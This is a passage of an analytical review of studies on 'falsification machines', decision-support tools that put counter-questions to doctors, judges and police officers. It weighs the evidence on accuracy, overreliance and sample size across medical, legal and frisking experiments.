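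Mamede, Hautz and colleagues tested the explanation directly in *Think Twice* (2020). They gave eight difficult cases to 167 physicians who had just taken the Swiss certification exam in internal medicine, and randomly assigned each physician to one of four ways of reviewing the cases. The physicians made an initial diagnosis, returned to the case and then made a final diagnosis. A correct diagnosis scored 1 and a partly correct one 0.5.

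| Task during the second look | Initial score | Final score | Seconds spent on the second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the case without further instructions | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79 |
| List findings for the initial diagnosis | 0.24 | 0.31 | 108 |
| List findings against it | 0.22 | 0.26 | 117 |
| List findings for and against it | 0.19 | 0.25 | 129 |

The average score rose from 0.22 to 0.26, a small but statistically significant improvement. The kind of second look made no significant difference. All three groups that listed evidence improved more than the group without instructions, but this could be chance, and they also spent longer on the task. The group that looked for contrary evidence didn't improve the most, which fits poorly with a design built around objections.

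However, these physicians had to find the contrary evidence themselves. A counter-question can include it, just as the electrocardiogram checklists listed the features to examine. *Think Twice* is therefore evidence against the idea that searching for contrary evidence is especially effective, but it did not test the effect of pointing to a particular finding.

The cases in *Think Twice* were also so hard that physicians had few right answers to change to wrong ones. If they changed 5% of their right answers to wrong ones, they needed to correct only about 6.5% of their wrong answers to produce the overall gain. At those rates, reconsidering would lower accuracy if more than about 57% of first answers were right. Both rates would probably differ in easier cases, but a gain on very hard cases does not guarantee one in an ordinary clinic.

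The difference between general and specific prompts explains some of the conflict. It accounts well for the checklist results and for the residents who barely reconsidered anything. It doesn't explain why the students in the trial by Lambe and colleagues gained nothing from a detailed procedure, while residents following a similar one improved a lot. Knowledge and difficulty seem to matter at least as much as the prompt.

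Studies in which students question virtual patients on a computer are closer to the setting of a falsification machine. In *Using Virtual Patients to Explore the Clinical Reasoning Skills of Medical Students*, software called eCREST prompted students to reassess their diagnoses as they gathered information. Most said this helped them consider alternatives, but some reassessed their diagnoses more or less at random. The students' opinions don't show whether their diagnoses became more accurate.

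In *Learning to diagnose accurately through virtual patients* (2021), the average accuracy score rose from 0.50 to 0.57 out of 1 during pauses for reflection. Participants who had these pauses finished with 0.58, compared with 0.55 for those who had none. The groups with pauses had started slightly lower, so the comparison may understate their progress. Even so, much of the apparent benefit of reflection may come from spending more time with the patient.

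### Looking for contrary evidence in court

Judges face a similar problem when they form an early view of a defendant's guilt. In *Facilitating falsification in legal decision making*, Maegherman (2021) used a survey, interviews and a case study to examine how judges deal with exonerating evidence and alternative scenarios. The results suggested that judges understand the need to look for evidence against their theory but struggle to do it. If so, reminding them of the principle will probably achieve little.

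Maegherman also ran experiments on three possible remedies: changing the order of the evidence, changing the instructions for explaining a decision, and training people to focus on falsification. In the first, law students read about a murder case with the incriminating and exonerating evidence in different orders. Evidence that came late had more influence on how likely they thought the suspect was to be guilty. A question asked just before a final decision might have more influence for the same reason, but the order of the evidence did not significantly affect how many students would convict.

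In the experiment on instructions, people decided another murder case and explained their decision. Those who had to set out how they reached it, or to apply the principle of falsification, used more exonerating evidence than people without special instructions, while those who only had to justify it did not. But the groups did not differ significantly in how guilty they thought the defendant was. People may have mentioned exonerating evidence because the instructions required it, after giving it little weight in the decision. Doctors who had to type answers to a falsification machine could likewise learn to write a sentence about the missing fever and keep the diagnosis anyway.

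Medical research suggests that people can learn a procedure for falsifying their conclusions without getting better at using it. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* (2022), some residents learned structured reflection by explaining it to others on video. Eleven of the 17 videos that the researchers analysed described the procedure perfectly. On later cases, however, these residents were no more accurate than the comparison group, and contradicting evidence made up no larger a share of the findings they mentioned.

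Maegherman found that law students paid more attention to alternative scenarios than research with the general public had suggested. Lawyers have some practice in considering another side, so experiments on lay people may exaggerate what a prompt would add for lawyers. We also can't estimate r and w from these experiments, because they measured how people used evidence and judged guilt, and we can count a change of verdict as a correction only if we know which verdict was right.

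### Making clinicians justify a prescription

Clinicians often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that antibiotics don't help. Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested software that prompted clinicians to justify such prescriptions in writing. The trial included 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Like a falsification machine, the software questioned a choice the clinician had just made. It gave no recommendation beforehand, but the prompt included treatment guidelines.

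The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment of acute respiratory infections*, starts from the possibility that clinicians already know the guidelines, in which case more information will not change much. The researchers therefore tested three interventions: the request for a justification, a list of alternative treatments, and emails comparing each clinician's prescribing with that of colleagues. They randomly assigned whole practices to receive none, one, two or all three.

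Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of the relevant visits with the justification prompt and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, reports an estimated reduction of 7.0 percentage points due to the prompt (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1).

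Without a control group, a smaller pilot would have made the prompts look highly successful. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell et al., 2016), prescribing for these infections fell from 24.7% to 5.2% within a year, but the fall was not significantly linked to any of the interventions. All the clinicians had completed an educational module beforehand and knew they were in a study.

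Linder and colleagues (2017) followed the practices in the main trial for another year after the interventions ended. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in practices that had used the justification prompt and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control practices, so most of the difference between the groups disappeared. This result gives some support to De Jong's worry that people will reflect only while a machine prompts them, and it is one of the few long-term results that bear on it.

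The prompt may not have worked by making clinicians reflect, though. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours of healthcare workers?*, a review of such methods, reports that in the pilot the clinician's justification went into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the clinician left the box empty, the record stated that "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A clinician could avoid both the writing and the embarrassing entry by cancelling the prescription, without thinking about the infection at all.

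*A systematic review of theoretical constructs in CDS literature*, which covers research on clinical decision support, likewise describes combining written justifications with peer comparison as involving stronger social influence and more effort. The emails about colleagues' prescribing are further evidence of a social cause. They did not ask clinicians to reconsider decisions about particular patients, but they too reduced inappropriate prescribing, by 5.2 percentage points, and more of their effect remained a year after they stopped. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of trials involving children, found that methods that included accountability and performance feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than digital tools alone.

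An experiment could separate the causes by showing two groups of clinicians the same guideline and asking both for a reason, but telling only one group that colleagues would see their answers. If inappropriate prescribing fell equally in both groups, having colleagues see the answers would not be the cause. A third group could see the guideline and click to continue without writing anything, which would show how much the writing adds.

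The direction of the pressure also matters. The software asked for a reason only when a clinician prescribed an antibiotic, so it always pushed against prescribing. That is reasonable for a common cold, where the right answer is known in advance. But when a doctor is choosing between flu and appendicitis, pressure to abandon the first choice would raise both r and w. Doctors might pay more attention to a falsification machine that recorded every answer for colleagues to read than to a private one, but it could also make them abandon right answers that they found hard to defend in writing.

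## Tests of complete falsification machines

Very few people have used a falsification machine in a study. Five bachelor's theses from a group in Nijmegen report experiments with one, and the group later interviewed clinicians about a more advanced prototype. Two of the theses, by van Eerdt and Venhuizen, and the interviews involved 40 people in total. None of these three studies measured whether decisions became more accurate.

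### Van Eerdt's pilot

Van Eerdt used an online questionnaire, partly because of COVID-19 restrictions. Of the 42 people who opened it, 20 finished, of whom eight were medical students and twelve were students of other subjects. They worked through two medical and two legal cases, choosing one of four answers to each after seeing a recommendation. In the first case of each kind, but not the second, a counter-question followed their answer and they could change it. After every case, participants rated how far the decision had been their own.

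Van Eerdt, not software, had written the questions, one for each possible answer, and all participants saw the same recommendations. The pilot therefore tested what it is like to face a question after a decision, but not the first prototype's method of finding one. The group mentioned a pilot with 20 participants that showed no clear trend in sense of agency when it published that prototype. This is almost certainly van Eerdt's study, because the number of participants and the cases match.

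Van Eerdt expected that in the medical cases the machine would strengthen the sense of agency more among medical students than among the other participants, because experts rely less on support systems. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest the opposite.

| | Medical students (8) | Other students (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical case with a counter-question | 6.22 | 5.08 |
| Medical case without one | 6.28 | 4.85 |
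| Legal case with a counter-question | 5.59 | 5.94 |
| Legal case without one | 6.09 | 5.33 |

These scores are calculated from the average ratings in the thesis. Van Eerdt gives 4.59 instead of 4.85 for the other students in the second medical case. This looks like an arithmetic error, and it doubles the machine's apparent benefit in that case.

Medical students had a slightly weaker sense of agency with the counter-question in the medical cases and a clearly weaker one in the legal cases. The other students had a stronger sense of agency with it in both kinds of case. Van Eerdt concludes, with heavy reservations, that the machine influenced the other students more.

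The legal cases cast doubt even on that. He included them as a baseline because neither group knew much about law, so both should have responded similarly. Instead, the medical students' score fell by half a point and the other students' rose by 0.6, a bigger contrast than in the medical cases. Chance is the most likely explanation, because in a group of eight, one student who rates independence four points lower lowers the group's score by a quarter of a point.

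The counter-question always came with the same two cases, so a difference in scores could be due to the cases themselves, even with more participants. People may be less sure of their judgement about a woman who shoots two robbers than about a group of men who throw a brick from a bridge. Giving half the participants the counter-question in the other case of each pair would have separated the effect of the question from the effect of the cases.

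Participants had 40 opportunities to change an answer after a counter-question and did so three times. All three changes came from the non-medical students. None of the cases had a correct answer, so the study can't show whether these changes made the answers more or less accurate. Van Eerdt's analysis also leaves out how many people chose the recommended answer, so it can't show whether the machine reduced overreliance.

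A mistake in the materials may have affected the non-medical students in particular. In the first medical case, the system recommended an overactive thyroid as the diagnosis. Participants could click for an explanation, but it listed tiredness, pale skin and slow thinking, which are typical of an underactive thyroid. The only objection in the counter-question was that the condition is rare, which would not have revealed the mistake. A participant without medical training could easily have accepted or rejected the recommendation because of the wrong symptoms.

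Of the 22 people who dropped out, six entered nothing and 16 stopped after the first case, which was one of the two with a counter-question. Van Eerdt suspects that the questionnaire looked too long or the case too difficult. Some may also have disliked being questioned, in which case the 20 who finished would be more tolerant of the machine than most users.

### Relevant and irrelevant questions

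In an experiment with medical students, Alhashime made a better comparison between a decision-support system with a falsification machine and one with questions unrelated to the case. Both versions interrupt people and take time, so a difference in results should come from the content of the questions.

Alhashime reports that the falsification machine may have affected the students' final decisions, that the students seemed to prefer it, and that their control appeared to increase, but warns that the sample was small. Accuracy was one of the three things the experiment set out to examine, but the thesis's abstract does not specify whether the final decisions became more or less accurate. The preference is also easy to explain, since the alternative was answering questions unrelated to the patient, which few doctors would enjoy. A group that was asked no questions would have shown whether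 the students wanted a machine to question them at all.

Van der Drift, whose machine asks questions instead of giving a recommendation, reports only a trend towards more meaningful human control. Researchers often use "trend" for a difference that could well be due to chance. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about overreliance, because this machine gives no recommendation for people to overrely on.

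Beukenkamp's blackjack study, *Falsification Machines*, measured players' sense of agency with a questionnaire. It concludes only that such machines "have not been fully proven" to strengthen that sense. Blackjack would have suited a test of accuracy, since mathematicians have worked out the best move for nearly every hand. A researcher could count how often players switched to the best move, or away from it, after a question. The theses by Alhashime and Beukenkamp are under permanent embargo, so other researchers can't check the size of their effects or repeat the experiments exactly.

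### Police officers deciding whom to search

Venhuizen tested a machine for preventive frisking, in which Dutch police search people for weapons in areas that the authorities have declared a security risk. Nine students and five police officers took part, and three of the officers had done this kind of work. Participants watched clips, each a few seconds long, of people on a square and decided whether to search the one passer-by highlighted in each clip. After most decisions a question or message appeared, and participants could then change their answer. The students saw 24 clips and the officers saw 20.

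Venhuizen falsely told half the participants that an algorithm had used smart cameras to pick out likely weapon carriers, which turned the highlighting into something like a recommendation to search. The other half knew that no such system was involved, so they were not really using a falsification machine as the group defines it. The false story had no clear effect on how people rated the prompts or on whether they felt criticised, but the sample was so small that the study could have missed a considerable effect.

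There were three kinds of prompts. The first asked participants how certain they were about their decision. The second gave a statistic about the local population, such as the share of weapon carriers who were women. The third gave a statistic about the participant's own decisions, such as the share of men among the people they had chosen to search.

Participants ranked eight prompts by relevance, with 7 points for the most relevant and 0 for the least. Students and officers both ranked "Are you sure you want to frisk this individual?" first and a statistic about the people walking past last. The officers gave the question an average of 5.2 points and the statistic an average of 1.2. Venhuizen had expected the population statistics to seem most relevant and the questions about certainty least.

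The top-ranked prompt is almost the same as "Are you sure?", the question that the group's first prototype uses when it has no strong objection. Venhuizen suspects that participants ranked the prompts by how much they liked them, and that they may like a question about certainty because it lets them confirm their own opinion. That would work against the machine's main purpose, which in this case was to make officers aware of their biases. The ranking therefore may not be a good reason for designers to stop searching for clever questions.

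The comparison was also biased against the statistics, because they described an invented population in which 70 out of 100 people owned a weapon. The officers' experience was of little use in judging these statistics. One officer said he considers a person either suspicious or not and doesn't think about percentages.

Still, a statistic led to one of the few changed decisions. An officer had decided not to search a person who was walking down some stairs and doing nothing unusual. The machine informed him that 95% of weapon carriers in this population carried luggage, and he changed his answer to yes. That statistic is nearly worthless without knowing how many other people carry luggage. Another of Venhuizen's example messages puts the share among all passers-by at 90%. If both figures hold, luggage raises the chance that someone has a weapon only from 70% to 74%:

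0.95 × 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.74

A machine meant to reduce bias had in effect given the officer a poor reason to search someone.

The officers received 18 prompts each, 90 in total, but Venhuizen found only four cases in which an officer changed his decision afterwards. One was probably a misunderstanding, and the other three came from the same officer, who was still unsure at the end in one case. As in van Eerdt's pilot, there was no way to tell whether a changed decision was better. Nobody knew which of the people in the clips, if any, had a weapon.

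#### How many prompts people wanted

No student gave a rating below neutral when asked about the number of prompts, although Venhuizen had expected people to want fewer. One student said that a prompt after every decision kept the task from becoming automatic. One officer first chose "the less the better", because his training had taught him to decide quickly and stay close to his first thought, but he later changed his answer to neutral. The other officers were neutral or wanted more prompts.

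These ratings do not show how often a machine should prompt people. Venhuizen had planned to compare prompts after half the decisions with prompts after all of them, but asked for ratings only after blocks that mixed the two or always used prompts. A session of 20 clips is also far too short for people to tire of a machine they might use every day for years.

#### Whether people felt criticised

All the officers disagreed or strongly disagreed that they had felt criticised. The students were more divided. One felt that the messages almost assumed a bias about ethnicity or age, and admitted that the assumption was probably right but "not very nice to hear". Another found it funny and said it had made him aware of his own bias. These reactions suggest that a prompt can be uncomfortable because it works, so removing everything that feels critical might also remove what is useful.

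Venhuizen found the participants' reflection shallow. Participants could explain their decisions in writing, and their reasons reached only the first of three levels of reflection, the question "Am I doing things right?" They did not go on to ask whether they were doing the right things or how they would know. The findings may also apply more to training than to work on the street. De Graaf, who built Venhuizen's software, considers three uses in the thesis *Reflection Machines in a Preventive Frisking Context* (2022): a machine that works with cameras in real time, a training tool and a refresher. According to Venhuizen, de Graaf argues that the training tool may be the better choice.

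### Clinicians and the back pain prototype

The police trainee whom Venhuizen interviewed before the experiment thought a falsification machine might be unnecessary, because police training already teaches officers to question their own actions. The six spine specialists who saw the group's back pain prototype raised a similar objection, that several of its questions concerned things they already check.

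This prototype is closer to a working product than the machines in the student experiments, because it generates four of its five questions from the patient's data and the predictions. But it displays questions without waiting for a decision, so strictly speaking it is not a falsification machine.

The specialists did see some use for the questions, as reminders and as a way to learn how the tool behaves. In interviews with Fischer and colleagues, they also said that a question could start a discussion with the patient or lead a clinician to consider a treatment other than the one with the best predicted outcome.

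The specialists' doubts deserve some weight, because they knew the tool behind the prototype well and could easily spot a pointless question. But that knowledge probably also left them with less to gain than most users. They expected novices to benefit more, but Fischer and colleagues did not interview any. A specialist who says she always asks about earlier operations may also sometimes forget, and an interview can't reveal how often. The study measured no decisions, so it can't show whether the questions work.

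The group did not use its proposed engagement questionnaire either, because it was developing the questionnaire at the same time. Fischer and Schraffenberger say in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that there is still no simple way to measure how much a person thinks while deciding with a machine. That makes a good trial harder to design, but researchers could already measure accuracy and overreliance.

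### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose people get 70% of their decisions right without a falsification machine and 80% right with one. An experiment with two groups needs enough decisions to distinguish this gain from luck. A standard approximation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In this formula, n is the number of decisions in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of right decisions without and with the machine. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the machine makes no difference. The value 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real (80% power). With p₁ = 70% and p₂ = 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 decisions per group.

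Smaller gains need far more.

| Right without the machine | Right with the machine | Decisions needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 290 |
| 39.5% | 45.4% | 1,100 |
| 70% | 75% | 1,250 |
| 95% | 97% | 1,500 |

The second row uses real results from a 1999 study by Friedman and colleagues, cited by Van Eerdt, in which two decision-support systems raised the share of correct diagnoses from 39.5% to 45.4%. 1,100 decisions per group would be enough only if a counter-question helped about as much as a whole decision-support system did in that study.

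Even if van Eerdt's cases had had correct answers, his 20 participants would have produced only 40 decisions with a counter-question and 40 without. An experiment that small has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80%. His participants also changed only 7.5% of their answers after a question. At that rate, accuracy could rise by at most 7.5 percentage points, and only if every change corrected a mistake, so a test designed to detect a ten-point gain would be too small.

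Comparing people's first and final answers seems more efficient, because only the changes count. If two out of three changes correct a wrong answer and the rest replace a right answer with a wrong one, a study needs about 70 changes to distinguish this from an even split with 80% power. If people change 7.5% of their answers, that means more than 900 decisions. The study would still need a comparison group, because people might have made the same changes just by looking at the case again.

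The formula also assumes that decisions are independent, but decisions by the same person are usually correlated. A careful doctor tends to be right in many cases, so her twentieth decision adds less information than a decision by someone new. If each person makes m decisions and the correlation between them is ρ, the number of decisions needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 decisions each and a modest correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the 290 decisions become about 840, or 42 people in each group. Recruiting that many is feasible with students but much harder with surgeons.

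A test of overreliance needs even more decisions, because only cases with wrong advice count. Detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% to 40% requires about 385 such cases per group. If the advice is wrong a quarter of the time, each group needs about 1,540 decisions, again before allowing for correlation. Researchers could make the advice wrong more often, but participants might then notice and stop trusting it, which would make the test less like ordinary practice.

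Small samples can't show that a machine is harmless either. None of Venhuizen's five officers reported feeling criticised, but if 45% of all officers would feel criticised, a random group of five would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

Venhuizen considered calculating a suitable sample size but decided against it, because the study explored people's experience and did not measure an effect. This is a fair reason for a first exploration. Van Eerdt suggested at least 100 people in each of his two groups and wrote that, strictly speaking, nothing can be concluded from his results.

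### Designers as testers

The people who developed the idea have also run the tests. Haselager and Schraffenberger supervised the theses by van Eerdt, Alhashime, van der Drift and Venhuizen, and both co-authored the study with the clinicians. Van Eerdt wrote both the cases and the counter-questions, so his questions could easily have fit the cases better than a real machine's would.

Participants probably also knew which answers the researchers hoped for. Venhuizen found the officers through personal contacts and told all participants that the system was meant to increase reflection. Someone who does an acquaintance a favour may hesitate to call the software annoying. This is a reason to give the favourable ratings little weight, though it is not unusual in a bachelor's thesis.

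Some of the group's favourable conclusions were reached without testing real users. *Reflection Machines Requirements to prevent the effects of micro-targeting in political scenarios* reports potential for a machine that makes people aware of political messages tailored to them. Its evidence is a thought experiment with imagined users and a simulated mock-up, which can illustrate how such a machine might work but not how voters would respond.

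Venhuizen recommended that the next study compare people who use the machine with a control group and measure short-term and long-term effects. When Fischer and colleagues summarised the group's work in March 2026, they described question types, a prototype, a way to generate questions and a proposed questionnaire, but no such trial.
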